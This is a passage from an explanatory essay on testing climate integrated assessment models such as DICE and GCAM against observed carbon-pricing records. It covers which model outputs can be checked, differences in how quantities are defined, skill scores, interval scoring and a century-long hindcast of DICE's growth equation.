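# Testing the predictive skill of integrated assessment models against the record of climate policy

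## What do integrated assessment models predict, and what policy record is there to test them on?

An integrated assessment model (IAM) is a computer model that links the economy, energy use, greenhouse gas emissions and often the climate to project the effects of climate policy over several decades. Researchers built the first ones mainly to estimate what it would cost to cut emissions. *Assessment of mitigation strategies as tools for risk management under future uncertainties* traces IAMs back to the Edmonds–Reilly model, which was used in the 1990 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. Two compact optimisation models, DICE and GLOBAL 2100, also date from those early years. Several of today's large IAMs began as models of energy and the economy, and their builders later added land use, food,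 water and climate.

A ministry might act on an IAM's estimate of how far emissions will fall at a given carbon price, or of the carbon price and loss of output that a given emissions target entails. Nobody could check either kind of estimate when the first models appeared, because no country had a carbon price. Governments have since run carbon taxes for more than thirty years and large carbon markets for more than twenty, so some of the old projections can now be compared with what happened.

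### One run, from population to a carbon price

DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, is small enough to follow almost by hand. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, built the first version around 1990, and Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, give the equations of the 2023 version. A run starts from numbers that the modellers supply. Population comes from United Nations projections and productivity growth from published studies of long-run growth. In each five-year period the world economy then produces output Q:

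Q = (1 − Λ) × (1 − Ω) × A × K^γ × L^(1−γ)

Here A is productivity, K is capital, L is labour and γ sets the weight of capital relative to labour. Λ is the share of output spent on cutting emissions, and Ω is the share that climate damage destroys.

DICE represents energy demand with a single ratio, σ, rather than modelling power stations, cars or boilers. This ratio is the tonnes of CO2 emitted per dollar of output when nobody tries to reduce emissions, and the modellers assume it falls by 1.5% a year at first. Industrial emissions are σ × output × (1 − μ), where μ, the control rate, is the fraction of emissions that policy removes.

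Larger models calculate that ratio from its parts. A team at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States maintains one such model, GCAM. *Hindcasting and IAMs* (Chaturvedi, Smith and colleagues, 2012) explains that in GCAM, demand for heating per square metre depends on how cold the climate is, how good the building's shell is, and income relative to the price of heat. Furnaces, boilers and heat pumps compete to supply the heat, each using a fuel or electricity, and the model calculates emissions from the fuel used. A carbon price raises the cost of each fuel in proportion to its carbon content, so gas furnaces lose market share to heat pumps and households use a little less heat.

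The carbon price itself is the cost of removing the last tonne. In DICE the share of output spent on cutting emissions is Λ = θ1 × μ^θ2, with θ2 well above one, so cost climbs faster than the control rate. At the top of the curve sits a "backstop", a set of technologies that could replace all fossil fuel, at a price that Barrage and Nordhaus put at $515 per tonne of CO2 in 2050. Dividing the extra cost of a slightly higher control rate by the extra tonnes it removes gives a simple rule:

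carbon price = backstop price × μ^(θ2 − 1)

The published results imply an exponent, θ2 − 1, of about 1.6. A control rate of 39% in 2050 therefore gives a price of 515 × 0.39^1.6, or roughly $114, compared with the reported $115. The other policies that Barrage and Nordhaus modeled fall on much the same curve.

| DICE-2023 run | Emissions avoided in 2050 | Carbon price in 2050 (2019 dollars per tonne of CO2) |
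|---|---|---|
| Baseline (current policy continues) | 10% | about 12 |
| Paris pledges of 2022, extended | 27% | 63 |
| Cost-benefit optimum | 39% | 115 |
| Warming limit of 2 °C | 55% | 200 |

The remaining equations turn emissions into CO2 in the air, then into warming, then into damage. Damage reaches 3.1% of output at 3 °C and feeds back into the output equation through Ω. Barrage and Nordhaus took the backstop price from a statistical analysis of runs by larger models, so DICE and those models partly share their estimate of what it costs to cut emissions. Similar cost estimates from DICE and the larger models are therefore weak evidence that either is right.

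### Cost-benefit and process-based models

DICE, FUND and PAGE are cost-benefit IAMs, highly aggregated models that weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the climate damage avoided. Their output can therefore include temperature. Under DICE's optimal policy, warming reaches 2.6 °C in 2100, compared with 3.6 °C in the baseline. Governments, including the US government, have used these models to calculate the social cost of carbon, which is the discounted damage from one more tonne of CO2.

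GCAM, REMIND and MESSAGE–GLOBIOM are process-based IAMs, which represent energy and land use in detail. *Decision-making under model misspecification* describes REMIND as an optimisation over time for many world regions, and MESSAGE–GLOBIOM as five modules (energy, land use, air pollution and greenhouse gases, the wider economy, and a simple climate model) that exchange results. Temperature is usually an input to these models. The user picks a climate goal and the model searches for a cheap way to reach it, which is called backcasting. According to the IPCC's *WG III contribution to the Sixth Assessment Report*, modellers impose the goal either by adjusting the carbon price until emissions fit or by setting a carbon budget, a ceiling on total CO2. The vast majority of these runs leave out climate damage.

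The label still covers a wide variety of models. In some, investors foresee the whole century perfectly, while in others they see only the present. Some models minimise cost, and others simulate behaviour that does not. Keppo, Butnar and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the possibility space*, complain with some justice that critics tend to treat all of them as one thing. A test of GCAM's building sector covers only that part of that model.

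### Baselines, policy runs and the single carbon price

An IAM estimates a policy's effect by comparing a run that includes the policy with a baseline run that differs only in leaving it out. The IPCC recognises several kinds of baseline, including runs with no climate policy, runs in which current policies continue or pledges are kept, and other runs with emission cuts, used for comparison. Barrage and Nordhaus use a current-policy baseline with a world carbon price of $6 per tonne, rising by 2.5% a year, and keep a zero-price run for reference. The estimated effect depends on which baseline is used. The optimal policy in the table removes 39% of 2050 emissions measured against no policy, but only about 32% measured against a baseline that has already removed 10%.

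As countries adopt climate policies, emissions in no-policy baselines also diverge from real emissions for reasons unrelated to the quality of the model. Matching a policy run to its baseline can be laborious too. The database behind the IPCC's sixth assessment holds 3,131 scenarios, of which 2,266 are global and 1,686 passed a check against historical trends. To measure policy effects from this database in *The fiscal implications of stringent climate policy*, Tol (2023) had to match policy runs to baselines by hand, using the scenario names.

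In most of these runs, the policy is a single carbon price, uniform across sectors and often across the world. Real governments instead set efficiency standards, subsidise wind farms and electric cars, close coal plants by law, and price some emissions at widely different rates. Modellers ignore this partly because of economic theory. A uniform price makes the cost of cutting the last tonne the same everywhere, which is the cheapest way to reach any given emissions total, so a model that minimises cost will produce one without modellers having to specify it.

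Most policy instruments can also be expressed as an equivalent price. Tol explains that any technical standard has an equivalent tax and that a subsidy is a negative tax. Permits that a government auctions work much like a tax whose rate fluctuates, while free permits work like a tax at the margin plus a gift of capital to the firms that receive them. If a modeller imposes an emissions limit without naming an instrument, the run still produces a shadow price, which is the carbon price equivalent to that limit, whether or not anyone pays it. Some models can also represent specific policy instruments. *Global Models*, documentation from the European research project PARIS REINFORCE, lists the instruments that each of eight models can represent, directly or after adjustment.

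The translation works better for emissions than for costs. A standard and a tax may cut emissions equally while the standard costs far more, because it forces expensive reductions in one place and leaves cheap ones unused in another. Barrage and Nordhaus call their own assumption of universal, harmonised prices "highly optimistic" and expect it to make policy look more effective than it will be. If a real policy costs more than a model projected, the model's technology costs may be wrong or the policy may be inefficient, and the total cost alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

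### Forecast, projection and scenario

People who build IAMs and people who criticise them often misunderstand each other over the terms "forecast", "conditional projection" and "scenario". A forecast is a claim about what will happen. A conditional projection is a claim about what will happen if certain assumptions hold, including assumptions about policy. An example is how far emissions will fall if the world adopts a given carbon price and population and productivity grow at given rates. A scenario is a consistent set of such assumptions and their consequences. The IPCC (2023) calls scenarios "plausible descriptions of how the future may develop", which is a weaker claim than that any of them is likely.

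Modellers say their runs belong under the last two headings. The IPCC states that "Scenarios are not predictions or forecasts", and the GCAM team uses the motto "Projections not forecasts" in its slides. The disclaimer is reasonable because nobody who builds an energy model can know which laws parliaments will pass. When Chaturvedi and colleagues started GCAM from 1990 data and ran it forward to 2010, it missed the growth in maize and palm fruit for fuel because the inputs contained no biofuel policies. They also cite an older worry that economic relationships, unlike physical ones, shift over time, so a model can fit one period and fail in the next. On this view, an IAM helps people think through consequences, keep their accounts consistent and see the limits of what is possible, and the exact figures matter less.

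But the IPCC itself reports that IAM results have guided many policy discussions on how fast emissions must fall, when they must reach net zero and how quickly new technologies must spread. Governments have long been aware of this influence. Tol (2022), in *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation*, recalls that Switzerland protested against a chapter on integrated assessment in the IPCC's second report. The stated grounds were procedural, but he writes that Swiss officials privately objected to the use of such models to tell governments what their carbon tax should be. An official who chooses a carbon tax of $63 because a model run shows a 27% cut in emissions at that price is relying on the run being about right, even if the modellers say it is not a forecast.

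Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2026) accept much of that complaint in *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines*. Writing about energy systems models, which are closely related to process-based IAMs, they argue that projections have been given more authority than the evidence supports. They want modellers to stop offering predictions ("this policy would increase wind capacity by 20–50%") and instead offer explanations that others can test ("this policy lowers interest rates, which makes wind cheaper to build"). One of their reasons is that nobody can compare a projection with observations that do not exist yet. That is true of a run published this year, but a 1995 projection for 2010 can now be checked. Tol draws the opposite conclusion, that researchers should test the models against the record that now exists.

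Tol's argument is stronger, at least for the parts of a model that describe how people respond to prices and policies. Researchers can test a conditional projection by picking the run whose assumptions came closest to what governments did and how economies grew. Where no such run exists, they may be able to make one by feeding the real inputs into the old model. Other parts are harder to test. Millner and McDermott (2016) point out that the economic side of cost-benefit IAMs often rests on untestable scenarios, or on structures that have faced little testing over the long periods for which people use them.

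### The policy record since 1990

Finland and Poland introduced the first carbon taxes in 1990. Norway and Sweden followed in 1991 and Denmark in 1992. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission limits for industrial countries, with a first accounting period from 2008 to 2012, although the United States never ratified it and Canada withdrew. In 2005 the European Union opened its emissions trading system, which caps the total emissions of power stations and heavy industry and lets firms trade permits. British Columbia introduced a carbon tax in 2008, a group of north-eastern American states began trading permits for power stations in 2009, and California, South Korea and China later opened their own permit markets. According to Tol, the first ex post study of a carbon tax, which estimates the tax's effect from data after the fact, did not appear until 2011, and the first calibration of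 a model to policy data not until 2014.

The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) reports 87 carbon pricing policies, seven more than a year earlier, covering just over 29% of world greenhouse gas emissions. India, Japan and Vietnam are among the newcomers, according to Zawya's *Global carbon emissions pricing raised record $107bln in 2025* (2026). Some policies have also been reversed, as when Canada abolished its federal fuel charge in April 2025 (H2 Bulletin, *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*, 2026). The average price has doubled in ten years to nearly $21 per tonne. If that is the average over the emissions covered, it comes to about $6 when spread over all emissions, the same as the price in the DICE baseline. By contrast, a good chance of staying below 2 °C required a price of around $100 in 2030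 in the median model in the IPCC's sixth assessment. Most of the available evidence therefore comes from low prices on part of the economy, while the projections that matter most to governments are for high prices on nearly all of it.

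## Which model outputs can be checked against observations?

An IAM run produces hundreds of numbers, but researchers can check only those that have a real-world record to compare against. Statistical offices, exchanges and tax authorities routinely record some of these quantities: fossil CO2 emissions, energy use, installed power capacity, fuel and permit prices, tax receipts, GDP and population. Researchers have to construct or estimate others from such records, for example a country's average carbon price or the effect of a tax on emissions. Nobody can observe the rest, such as what emissions would have been without a policy that went ahead, how much GDP that policy cost, or the damage from warming that has not happened.

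Tol may be right that most of the variables the models generate are "directly observed", but these don't include the numbers a ministry most wants: the emissions a policy avoids and what the policy costs.

### Quantities that agencies record

Even fossil CO2 emissions are calculated, because nobody meters every chimney and exhaust pipe. The standard series comes from the Global Carbon Project, an international research network. It starts from a dataset derived largely from United Nations energy statistics (Friedlingstein, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026, *Global Carbon Budget 2025*). The team extends this to the latest year with growth rates from the Energy Institute, an industry body, and substitutes better sources where it finds them, such as the inventories that industrial countries submit to the UN. The newest edition, *Global Carbon Budget 2026*, puts fossil emissions for 2025 at 10.5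 billion tonnes of carbon, plus or minus 0.5 billion (about 5%) at one standard deviation.

An error of 5% is small enough for testing a twenty-year projection, because rival projections over such a period can differ by tens of percent, but it is far too large for measuring the effect of carbon pricing on world emissions. Three of the five statistical studies that Tol compares find that emissions fall by about 0.1% for each dollar of carbon price. At that rate, an average price of $6 per tonne over all emissions would have lowered them by 0.6%, or about 0.2 billion tonnes of CO2, while the uncertainty is nearly 2 billion tonnes. Better data would not help much, because fossil emissions rose by more than 0.6% in both 2024 and 2025 for other reasons. Tests of the response to a carbon price therefore need countries, sectors or firms where the price is high.

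The concentration of CO2 in the air is known to within 0.1 parts per million, better than almost anything else an IAM projects, but it is less useful for checking projections than that precision suggests. Its annual growth fell by 3.6 billion tonnes of carbon between 2024 and 2025, mainly because forests and soils took up more carbon after the 2023–24 El Niño ended, even though fossil emissions rose by 1.2%. Atmospheric measurements also can't provide a precise check on emissions statistics. *Global Carbon Budget 2026* reports that subtracting the carbon that stayed in the air or went into land and ocean from the carbon emitted leaves an average of 0.6 billion tonnes a year since 1959, slightly more than the stated error in fossil emissions.

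Energy records are shorter. Wilson, Guivarch and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating process-based integrated assessment models of climate change mitigation*, note that few agencies collected energy data systematically before the 1970s, and that the gaps are worse in developing countries. For most of the world, the International Energy Agency (IEA) now compiles balances of fuel production and use, the United Nations compiles population data, and the World Bank compiles GDP data.

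Exchanges and auctions record permit prices to the cent, but prices vary within a year. In 2023, European Union permits ranged from about €66 to €97 per tonne of CO2 and averaged €84. Many IAMs run in steps of five or ten years, and Wilson and colleagues point out that each step represents a multi-year average. A fair check therefore averages the observations over the same years. Comparing a model's 2020 value with observations from 2020 alone would mostly test whether the modellers had foreseen the pandemic.

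A variable's usefulness as a test also depends on how strongly policy affects it. Policy hardly affects population, so an accurate population figure is no evidence that a model represents the effects of policy well. Carbon tax receipts are at the other extreme, because they can change directly with a political decision. H2 Bulletin reports that they fell by 20% in 2025, largely because Canada ended its fuel charge, and a model could have missed that fall simply by not anticipating the decision. The most informative variables are those in between, such as energy use, the mix of fuels, emissions, and the permit price under a known cap, because they respond to policy through the behaviour of firms and households, which the model is supposed to represent.

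### Quantities that researchers construct

No country has one carbon price. Rates differ by fuel and sector, and much of the economy pays nothing. Our World in Data's *Emissions-weighted carbon price* (2026) presents a series for 1989 to 2025 that Dolphin and Merkle built for the research institute Resources for the Future, using the World Carbon Pricing Database, a record of carbon prices by sector and fuel. They weight each price by its share of emissions:

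average price = Σ (pᵢ × eᵢ) / E

Here pᵢ is the price on one fuel in one sector, eᵢ is the emissions from that fuel in that sector, and E is the country's total emissions.

The weights used to average carbon prices can distort a test. Suppose two sectors emit 50 tonnes each and one pays a carbon tax of $40 per tonne, so the average price is $20. If the tax then cuts that sector's emissions to 30 tonnes, the average falls to $15, although the tax has not changed. Weighting by current emissions therefore understates the policy's strength and overstates its effect per dollar. Weighting by emissions from a fixed year before the tax avoids the problem.

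Researchers also have to decide which taxes to count. The OECD's *Effective Carbon Rates 2025* (2025) adds fuel excise duties to carbon taxes and permit prices, after converting a duty per litre into a price per tonne of CO2. In the 79 countries it covers, carbon taxes and permit markets applied to almost 27% of greenhouse gas emissions in 2023, and including duties raises the share to 44%. In the countries of the EU permit market, the average rate on road transport was €207 per tonne, mainly because of duties that governments introduced long before they had climate policies. Motorists respond to the total price at the pump, which is a good reason to count duties when explaining the level of fuel use. However, a model's carbon price usually comes on top of existing taxes, so a policy run should be tested against the change in the total rate since the model's base year.

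Measuring a tax's effect on emissions takes one more step, because a researcher has to estimate a baseline, which is what emissions would have been without the tax. Carbon tax efficacy is the percentage cut in emissions from that baseline for each dollar of carbon price per tonne of CO2. It depends on both the average price and the baseline, so errors in either one affect the result. The highest of the five estimates that Tol uses is about ten times the lowest.

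Emissions from land use belong here too, although emissions tables often list them beside fossil emissions. Researchers calculate them with bookkeeping models, which track the carbon in plants and soil as people clear forest, abandon fields or plant trees. The estimate for 2025 is the average of three such models, 1.2 billion tonnes of carbon, plus or minus 0.7 billion. Checking an IAM's land-use emissions against this estimate therefore compares one model with three others, and only a very large gap would count against the IAM.

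### Quantities nobody observes

A baseline describes what would happen without a policy, so it can be checked directly only before the policy starts or in places that never adopt it. Otherwise, it can only be estimated. Wilson and colleagues add that IAM baselines change over time, which makes it hard to separate the drivers of change, such as economic growth, from the system's response to them.

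The cost of a policy is even harder to check. Suppose a model projects that a carbon tax will leave GDP 1% below baseline after ten years. If baseline growth is 2.1% a year, growth with the tax would be about 2.0%, a difference smaller than many routine revisions to growth figures. Observed growth of 2.0% is consistent with a cost of 1%, no cost, or a small gain, depending on how fast the economy would have grown without the tax.

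A shadow price can sometimes be checked against an observed price. If a government caps emissions from power stations and a model run imposes the same cap, the shadow price can reasonably be compared with the permit price. But if the government also subsidises wind farms, permits become cheaper because the market has fewer cuts left to make, while the shadow price in a run without subsidies is still the price of making all the cuts. According to Tol, the IPCC's scenario database reports explicit taxes, permit prices and shadow prices all as carbon prices, so anyone using a figure from it has to find out which kind it is.

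The social cost of carbon is harder to check against observations. Governments take their official values from models, so agreement between DICE and the US government's figure would not confirm DICE. The calculation adds up damage over centuries and discounts it at a rate that, in the usual formula, equals δ + η × g, where δ is how much less people care about later welfare, g is the growth of consumption, and η sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people become richer. Millner and McDermott (2016), in *Model confirmation in climate economics*, work through a case with δ at 1% and η at 2. Damage of $100 a century from now is worth about $5 today if consumption grows by 1% a year, and about $0.70 if it grows by 2%. The coming century's growth rate will eventually be observed, but δ and η are partly ethical choices, so no record could show them to be wrong.

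Damage at high warming has not been observed because the world has not yet warmed that much. According to *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026), the world was 1.26 °C warmer in 2016–2025 than in 1850–1900. In DICE, damage rises with the square of warming, so its figure of 3.1% of output at 3 °C implies about 0.55% at 1.26 °C. If damage were also 0.55% today but rose with the cube of warming, it would reach 7.4% at 3 °C. Even a perfect measurement of present damage could not distinguish between the two curves, and present damage is only estimated.

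The table compares these variables. In its last column, a "wrong policy assumption" means that governments' actions differed from those assumed in the run, so the error does not come from the model's equations.

| Variable | Data source | Length and accuracy of record | How far policy moves it | What a mismatch would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recorded** | | | | |
| Fossil CO2 emissions | *Global Carbon Budget 2026* | From 1850; about ±5% worldwide | Moderately | Error in growth, energy demand or fuel mix, or wrong policy assumption |
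| Energy use | IEA, UN, national statistics | Good from the 1970s in rich countries, patchy elsewhere | Moderately | Error in demand growth or in the response to prices |
| Installed capacity | National statistics, IEA | Decades; good for large plants, weaker for rooftop solar | Strongly | Wrong technology costs or growth limits, or missing subsidies |
| Fuel prices | Commodity markets, energy agencies | Decades; accurate, with or without tax | Weakly before tax, strongly after it | Wrong supply or demand, or a shock such as a war |
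| Permit prices | Exchanges, auctions, World Bank | EU from 2005; very accurate | Strongly, through the cap | Wrong cost of cutting emissions, if the cap matches |
| Carbon tax receipts | Finance ministries, World Bank | From 1990; accurate | Almost entirely | Exemptions, or wrong rate or tax base |
| GDP | National accounts, World Bank | Most countries since the mid-20th century; often revised | Slightly | Faulty growth model, or faulty scenario if growth was an input |
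| Population | United Nations | From 1950; good where censuses are regular | Hardly | Faulty scenario |
| **Constructed** | | | | |
| Average carbon price | Our World in Data, OECD | From 1989; depends on weights and on which taxes count | Almost entirely | Usually a wrong policy assumption |
| Effect of a tax on emissions | Statistical studies | From the 1990s; estimates differ tenfold | It is the effect of policy | Wrong response to prices |
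| Land-use emissions | *Global Carbon Budget 2026* | From 1850; error over half the estimate | Moderately, through forest protection | Little, unless the gap is very large |
| **Never observed** | | | | |
| Baseline after policy starts | None; comparison with similar places | No record | Not at all, by definition | No direct mismatch possible |
| GDP loss from baseline | None; statistical estimates | No record | It is the effect of policy | No direct mismatch possible |
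| Shadow price | None; permit price if the cap matches | No record of its own | Strongly, through the limit | Wrong cost of cutting emissions, in the matched case only |
| Social cost of carbon | None; official values come from models | No record | Slightly, through future warming | No direct mismatch possible |
| Damage at high warming | None; present damage, extrapolated | No record above about 1.4 °C | Not at a given temperature | Nothing until the warming occurs |

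### Differences of definition that look like errors

A projection and a record can use the same name for different measures, as often happens with GDP. Economists add up the output of different countries either at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity (PPP), which values the same goods equally everywhere. Poor countries count for more at PPP because rents and services such as haircuts are cheaper there. If a rich country with an output of 100 grows by 2% a year, and a poor country with an output of 20 at market rates or 50 at PPP grows by 6% a year, their joint output rises over twenty years by 77% at market rates and by 106% at PPP. A model that projected both countries perfectly at market rates would therefore appear to have missed 29 percentage points of growth if it were checked against PPP data. Its projection of emissions per dollar of output would also appear wrong.

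Mismatched units cause larger errors and are easier to fix. Carbon scientists measure emissions in tonnes of carbon, while governments use tonnes of CO2. One tonne of carbon is equivalent to 3.664 tonnes of CO2, so a tax of $100 per tonne of carbon, the unit in Nordhaus's early papers, is about $27 per tonne of CO2. Prices also have to be converted to a common currency and year, because the average price from Our World in Data is in 2021 dollars, the OECD's rates are in 2023 euros, and the current DICE uses 2019 dollars.

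"Emissions" can refer to several totals. Friedlingstein and colleagues explain that the IEA, the Energy Institute and the US Energy Information Administration generally count only the burning of fossil fuels, while the Global Carbon Project also counts cement and other industrial processes and subtracts the CO2 that hardened cement slowly reabsorbs. Adding land use can turn a fall in emissions into a rise. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports a projected fall of 0.4% in fossil emissions in 2026, but a rise in the total including land use from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes of CO2, because of peat fires and forest loss in south-east Asia. A model that had projected a small fall in "CO2 emissions" for 2026 could be right or wrong depending on whether land use is counted.

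Gross and net emissions differ widely on land. Permanent deforestation releases about 3.8 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, and according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, new and restored forests take up around half as much. The distinction also affects carbon tax revenue, which Tol calculates as the carbon price times gross emissions, treating payments for removing CO2 as a separate expense. A carbon tax could therefore still raise a lot of revenue when net emissions are zero.

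National inventories and the Global Carbon Budget separate human from natural carbon uptake differently. Under UN reporting rules, governments typically count all uptake on land they call managed, including the extra growth caused by higher CO2 levels. The Global Carbon Budget counts that extra growth as part of the natural sink. Inventories therefore show lower land-use emissions for the same forests, and an IAM that follows one convention will seem biased when compared with data that follow the other.

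Carbon prices have a similar trap, since the advertised rate is often far from what firms pay. The World Bank's price database shows only the main rate in each jurisdiction on 1 April and warns that prices are "not directly comparable". Free permits are the chief reason in emissions trading. The OECD calculates both the permit price and the average that firms pay for each tonne after free permits:

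| Sector, 2023 | Permit price (€ per tonne of CO2) | Share of permits given free | Average paid (€ per tonne) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU electricity | 83.60 | 2.3% | 81.65 |
| EU industry | 83.60 | 77.7% | 18.65 |
| Canadian industry | 43.29 | 89.8% | 4.43 |
| Chinese electricity | 8.34 | 100% | 0 |

The €83.60 price is the one to use when testing how the emissions of European industry respond, because free permits still work like a tax at the margin. For revenue or the burden on firms, €18.65 is the right price. If everybody paid the average price of $21 on the 29% of emissions that carbon pricing covers, governments would have raised roughly three times the $107 billion they collected in 2025. Unlike free permits, exemptions remove the incentive as well as the payment. The OECD finds that firms covered by both a carbon tax and a permit system often pay a reduced tax, so adding a country's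 tax to its permit price can overstate what those firms face.

Finally, past observations can be revised. Friedlingstein and colleagues warn that this applies to all their data points, "not just the latest year". The 2026 edition raised past fossil emissions by around 0.3 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, which Carbon Brief attributes largely to a lower estimate of how much CO2 cement reabsorbs. That is more than the 0.2 billion tonnes by which carbon pricing has lowered world emissions, according to the rough arithmetic above. GDP revisions can be much larger. In 2014 Nigeria's statisticians raised their GDP figure for 2013 by 89% after updating their methods. Because an old model started from the data available at the time, comparing growth since the start year is usually fairer than comparing levels, provided the revision changed all years by a similar proportion.

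### Inputs and outputs

A variable can be used to test a model only if there are good data on it and the model generated it. The Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium (IAMC), the modelling teams' association, lists the usual inputs in its *Scientific Working Group on Evaluation and Diagnostics* as population, economic growth, the features and availability of technologies, and policy. The outputs are energy supply and demand, farm output, land use, energy and food prices, carbon prices and the cost of policy. GDP and population, two of the best-recorded variables in the table, are therefore usually inputs to a process-based IAM. If actual world GDP is lower than the figure in such a run, the error comes from the growth scenario that the model was given.

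Millner and McDermott apply this argument to cost-benefit IAMs. PAGE and FUND take economic growth from external scenarios, which contain no equation to fit to past data. DICE calculates growth itself. In the version they examined, productivity growth declines slowly from an initial rate towards a lower one, and both the initial rate and the speed of decline can be estimated from historical data. Millner and McDermott could therefore fit the equation to one period of US data, use the model to project the next period, and compare the projection with what happened. They used the actual labour supply throughout, so their test covers productivity and investment but not population.

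An outside scenario can also be scored once the period it covers has passed. Millner and McDermott accept that a scenario may turn out well, but argue that its success gives no reason to trust the next one, because no fixed rule produced both. This seems right for a scenario that a committee wrote once, but too strong for a series such as the United Nations population projections. The UN has published many rounds, and the errors in past rounds help us estimate the size of future ones. That record is evidence about the UN's demographers, and doesn't show that an IAM using their numbers has predictive skill.

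Outside inputs also make a model easier to test. A researcher can replace the old growth scenario with actual GDP, rerun the model, and see how much of the error in energy use remains. In a model that generates its own growth, errors in growth and energy use are harder to separate, because a mistake in productivity also affects investment, output and emissions.

The same variable can be an input in one run and an output in another. Researchers can test the predicted fall in emissions if the modeller sets a carbon tax, or the predicted carbon price if the modeller sets an emissions limit. In the optimal run of DICE, the carbon price is a recommendation. Actual prices well below it show that governments did not follow the recommendation, but not whether the model's cost estimates were correct.

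## How is a model scored, and how well do models reproduce the past?

Even when there is good data on a variable the model generated, a researcher has to decide how large an error counts as a failure. A 10% error in a country's emissions after twenty years would be a good result if its economy had changed greatly, but a poor one if emissions had barely changed. Forecasters therefore usually compare the model's error with that of a simple rule, such as assuming that nothing will change.

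### Squared error and the choice of benchmark

The most common measure of error is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared gaps between projection and outturn over N observations:

MSE = (1/N) × Σ (projection − outturn)²

Squaring gives large misses a lot of weight, so one error of 10 counts as much as a hundred errors of 1. The skill score S then compares the model with a benchmark:

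S = 1 − MSE(model) / MSE(benchmark)

A perfect model scores 1, a model no better than the benchmark scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0, with no lower limit.

Suppose a country emits 30 million tonnes of CO2 in the starting year and 38 million twenty years later. A model projected 42 million, and extending the earlier trend would have given 36 million. With only one observed outcome, the MSE is the squared error.

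| Forecast | Value | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 42 | +4 | 16 |
| No change | 30 | −8 | 64 |
| Continued trend | 36 | −2 | 4 |

The model's skill is 1 − 16/64 = 0.75 against the no-change benchmark and 1 − 16/4 = −3 against the trend. Because the same projection can beat one benchmark and do much worse than another, a study that reports only one deserves some suspicion. For a quantity that has been growing for decades, the trend is the fairer choice, because anyone could have extrapolated it at the time. If the trend predicts the level of emissions better than an IAM does, that is a reason to doubt the IAM. But a ministry still can't use the trend to estimate what a carbon tax would do, because the trend doesn't include one.

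Snyder, Link and Calvin (2017), in *Evaluation of integrated assessment model hindcast experiments*, propose a set of measures for IAMs based on the square root of the MSE, the RMSE, which has the same units as the variable itself. They prefer it to the average absolute error because its square splits into two parts:

RMSE² = bias² + (variability error)²

Bias is the average projection minus the average observation. The variability error is the error that remains after subtracting each series' own average. If the observations are 10, 12 and 14 and the model projects 12, 14 and 16, the error is all bias, because the model projects the right growth but starts 2 too high. If the observations are 11, 12 and 13 and the model projects 13, 12 and 11, the bias is zero, but the model projects a fall instead of a rise.

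Snyder and colleagues also divide the RMSE by the standard deviation of the observations. A ratio of 1 corresponds to a skill score of zero against the observed average, and a ratio of 2 to a score of −3. They point out that nobody could have used the observed average as a forecast, since it is unknown until the period ends. It can also be too easy to beat, because a strong trend inflates the standard deviation, so their stricter version divides by the scatter of the observations around a trend line. They fit that line to the test years, so this version also depends on hindsight, and a model that does badly on it may still beat a trend line drawn at the start of the period.

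Squared errors in tonnes or gigawatts let big countries and big technologies dominate the score. *Accuracy indicators for evaluating retrospective performance of energy system models* (Wen, Jaxa-Rozen and Trutnevyte, 2022) compares 24 measures on one electricity model run for 31 European countries and recommends five. Three are symmetric percentage errors, which typically divide the gap by the average of the projected and actual values, so projecting 42 when the actual value is 38 gives an error of 4/40, or 10%. The fourth takes logarithms before squaring, which makes projecting half the real solar capacity as bad as projecting double it, and the fifth compares growth.

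### Scoring a range

Some models produce a range rather than a single number. The simplest check on these ranges is their coverage, the share of actual outcomes that fall inside them. A model's 90% intervals should contain about 90% of outcomes. If they contain far fewer, the model is overconfident, and if they contain nearly all, it is underconfident. But a forecaster can easily achieve 90% coverage with uninformative ranges, by giving zero to infinity nine times out of ten and, the tenth time, a range certain to miss.

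A proper scoring rule removes that temptation, because forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. For a 90% interval, one such rule is the interval score, where lower is better:

interval score = width + 20 × distance by which the outturn falls outside

With an outturn of 38, the interval 36–48 scores 12. The interval 40–44 is much narrower but misses by 2, so it scores 4 + 20 × 2 = 44. The very wide interval 10–90 scores 80. The factor of 20 rewards forecasters for reporting the 90% interval they believe. Moving the upper end out by one unit always adds 1 to the score, and removes 20 if the outturn lies beyond it, so widening lowers the expected score until the chance of an outturn above the upper end has dropped to 1 in 20. The same holds at the lower end, which leaves 90% in the middle.

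### A century of growth in DICE

Climate scientists routinely run their models over the past 150 years and compare the results with measured temperatures. Millner and McDermott did a similar test of the growth model in DICE, asking how well it would have predicted the growth of a major economy in the 20th century. They chose the United States, which has detailed records and was at the technological frontier for much of that time, and used data for 1870–2010.

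For their first forecast, Millner and McDermott fitted the productivity equation to the fifty years up to 1920 and calculated 95% confidence intervals for its parameters. They then ran the model forward to calculate capital and output, deliberately making the test easier by giving it the actual labour supply. The equation fitted the training years well but greatly underestimated productivity in the second half of the century. The error in GDP was larger still, because underestimating productivity lowers output, which reduces investment and therefore the capital stock in every later year. The data up to 1920 contained no sign of the boom after the Second World War, and Millner and McDermott remark that the forecast would have looked perfectly plausible to economists at the time.

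A poor forecast from one starting year proves little, so the study repeated the exercise for every year from 1900 to 1980, each time fitting the model to the previous 30 years and forecasting the next 30. In most of these windows, actual growth fell outside the forecast interval. The study also used 50-year windows, with forecasts starting in each year from 1920 to 1960. With these longer windows, the model did poorly before the war but well after it. A researcher who had looked only at the last sixty years of data would probably have overestimated the accuracy of its long-run forecasts.

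Thirty years may sound short for a climate model, but under common settings of DICE about half of the social cost of carbon depends on what happens within that time. (How DICE's own published projections turned out is a separate question, taken up later.)

The result is damaging, though I would not read it as saying that the model is useless, and neither do Millner and McDermott.

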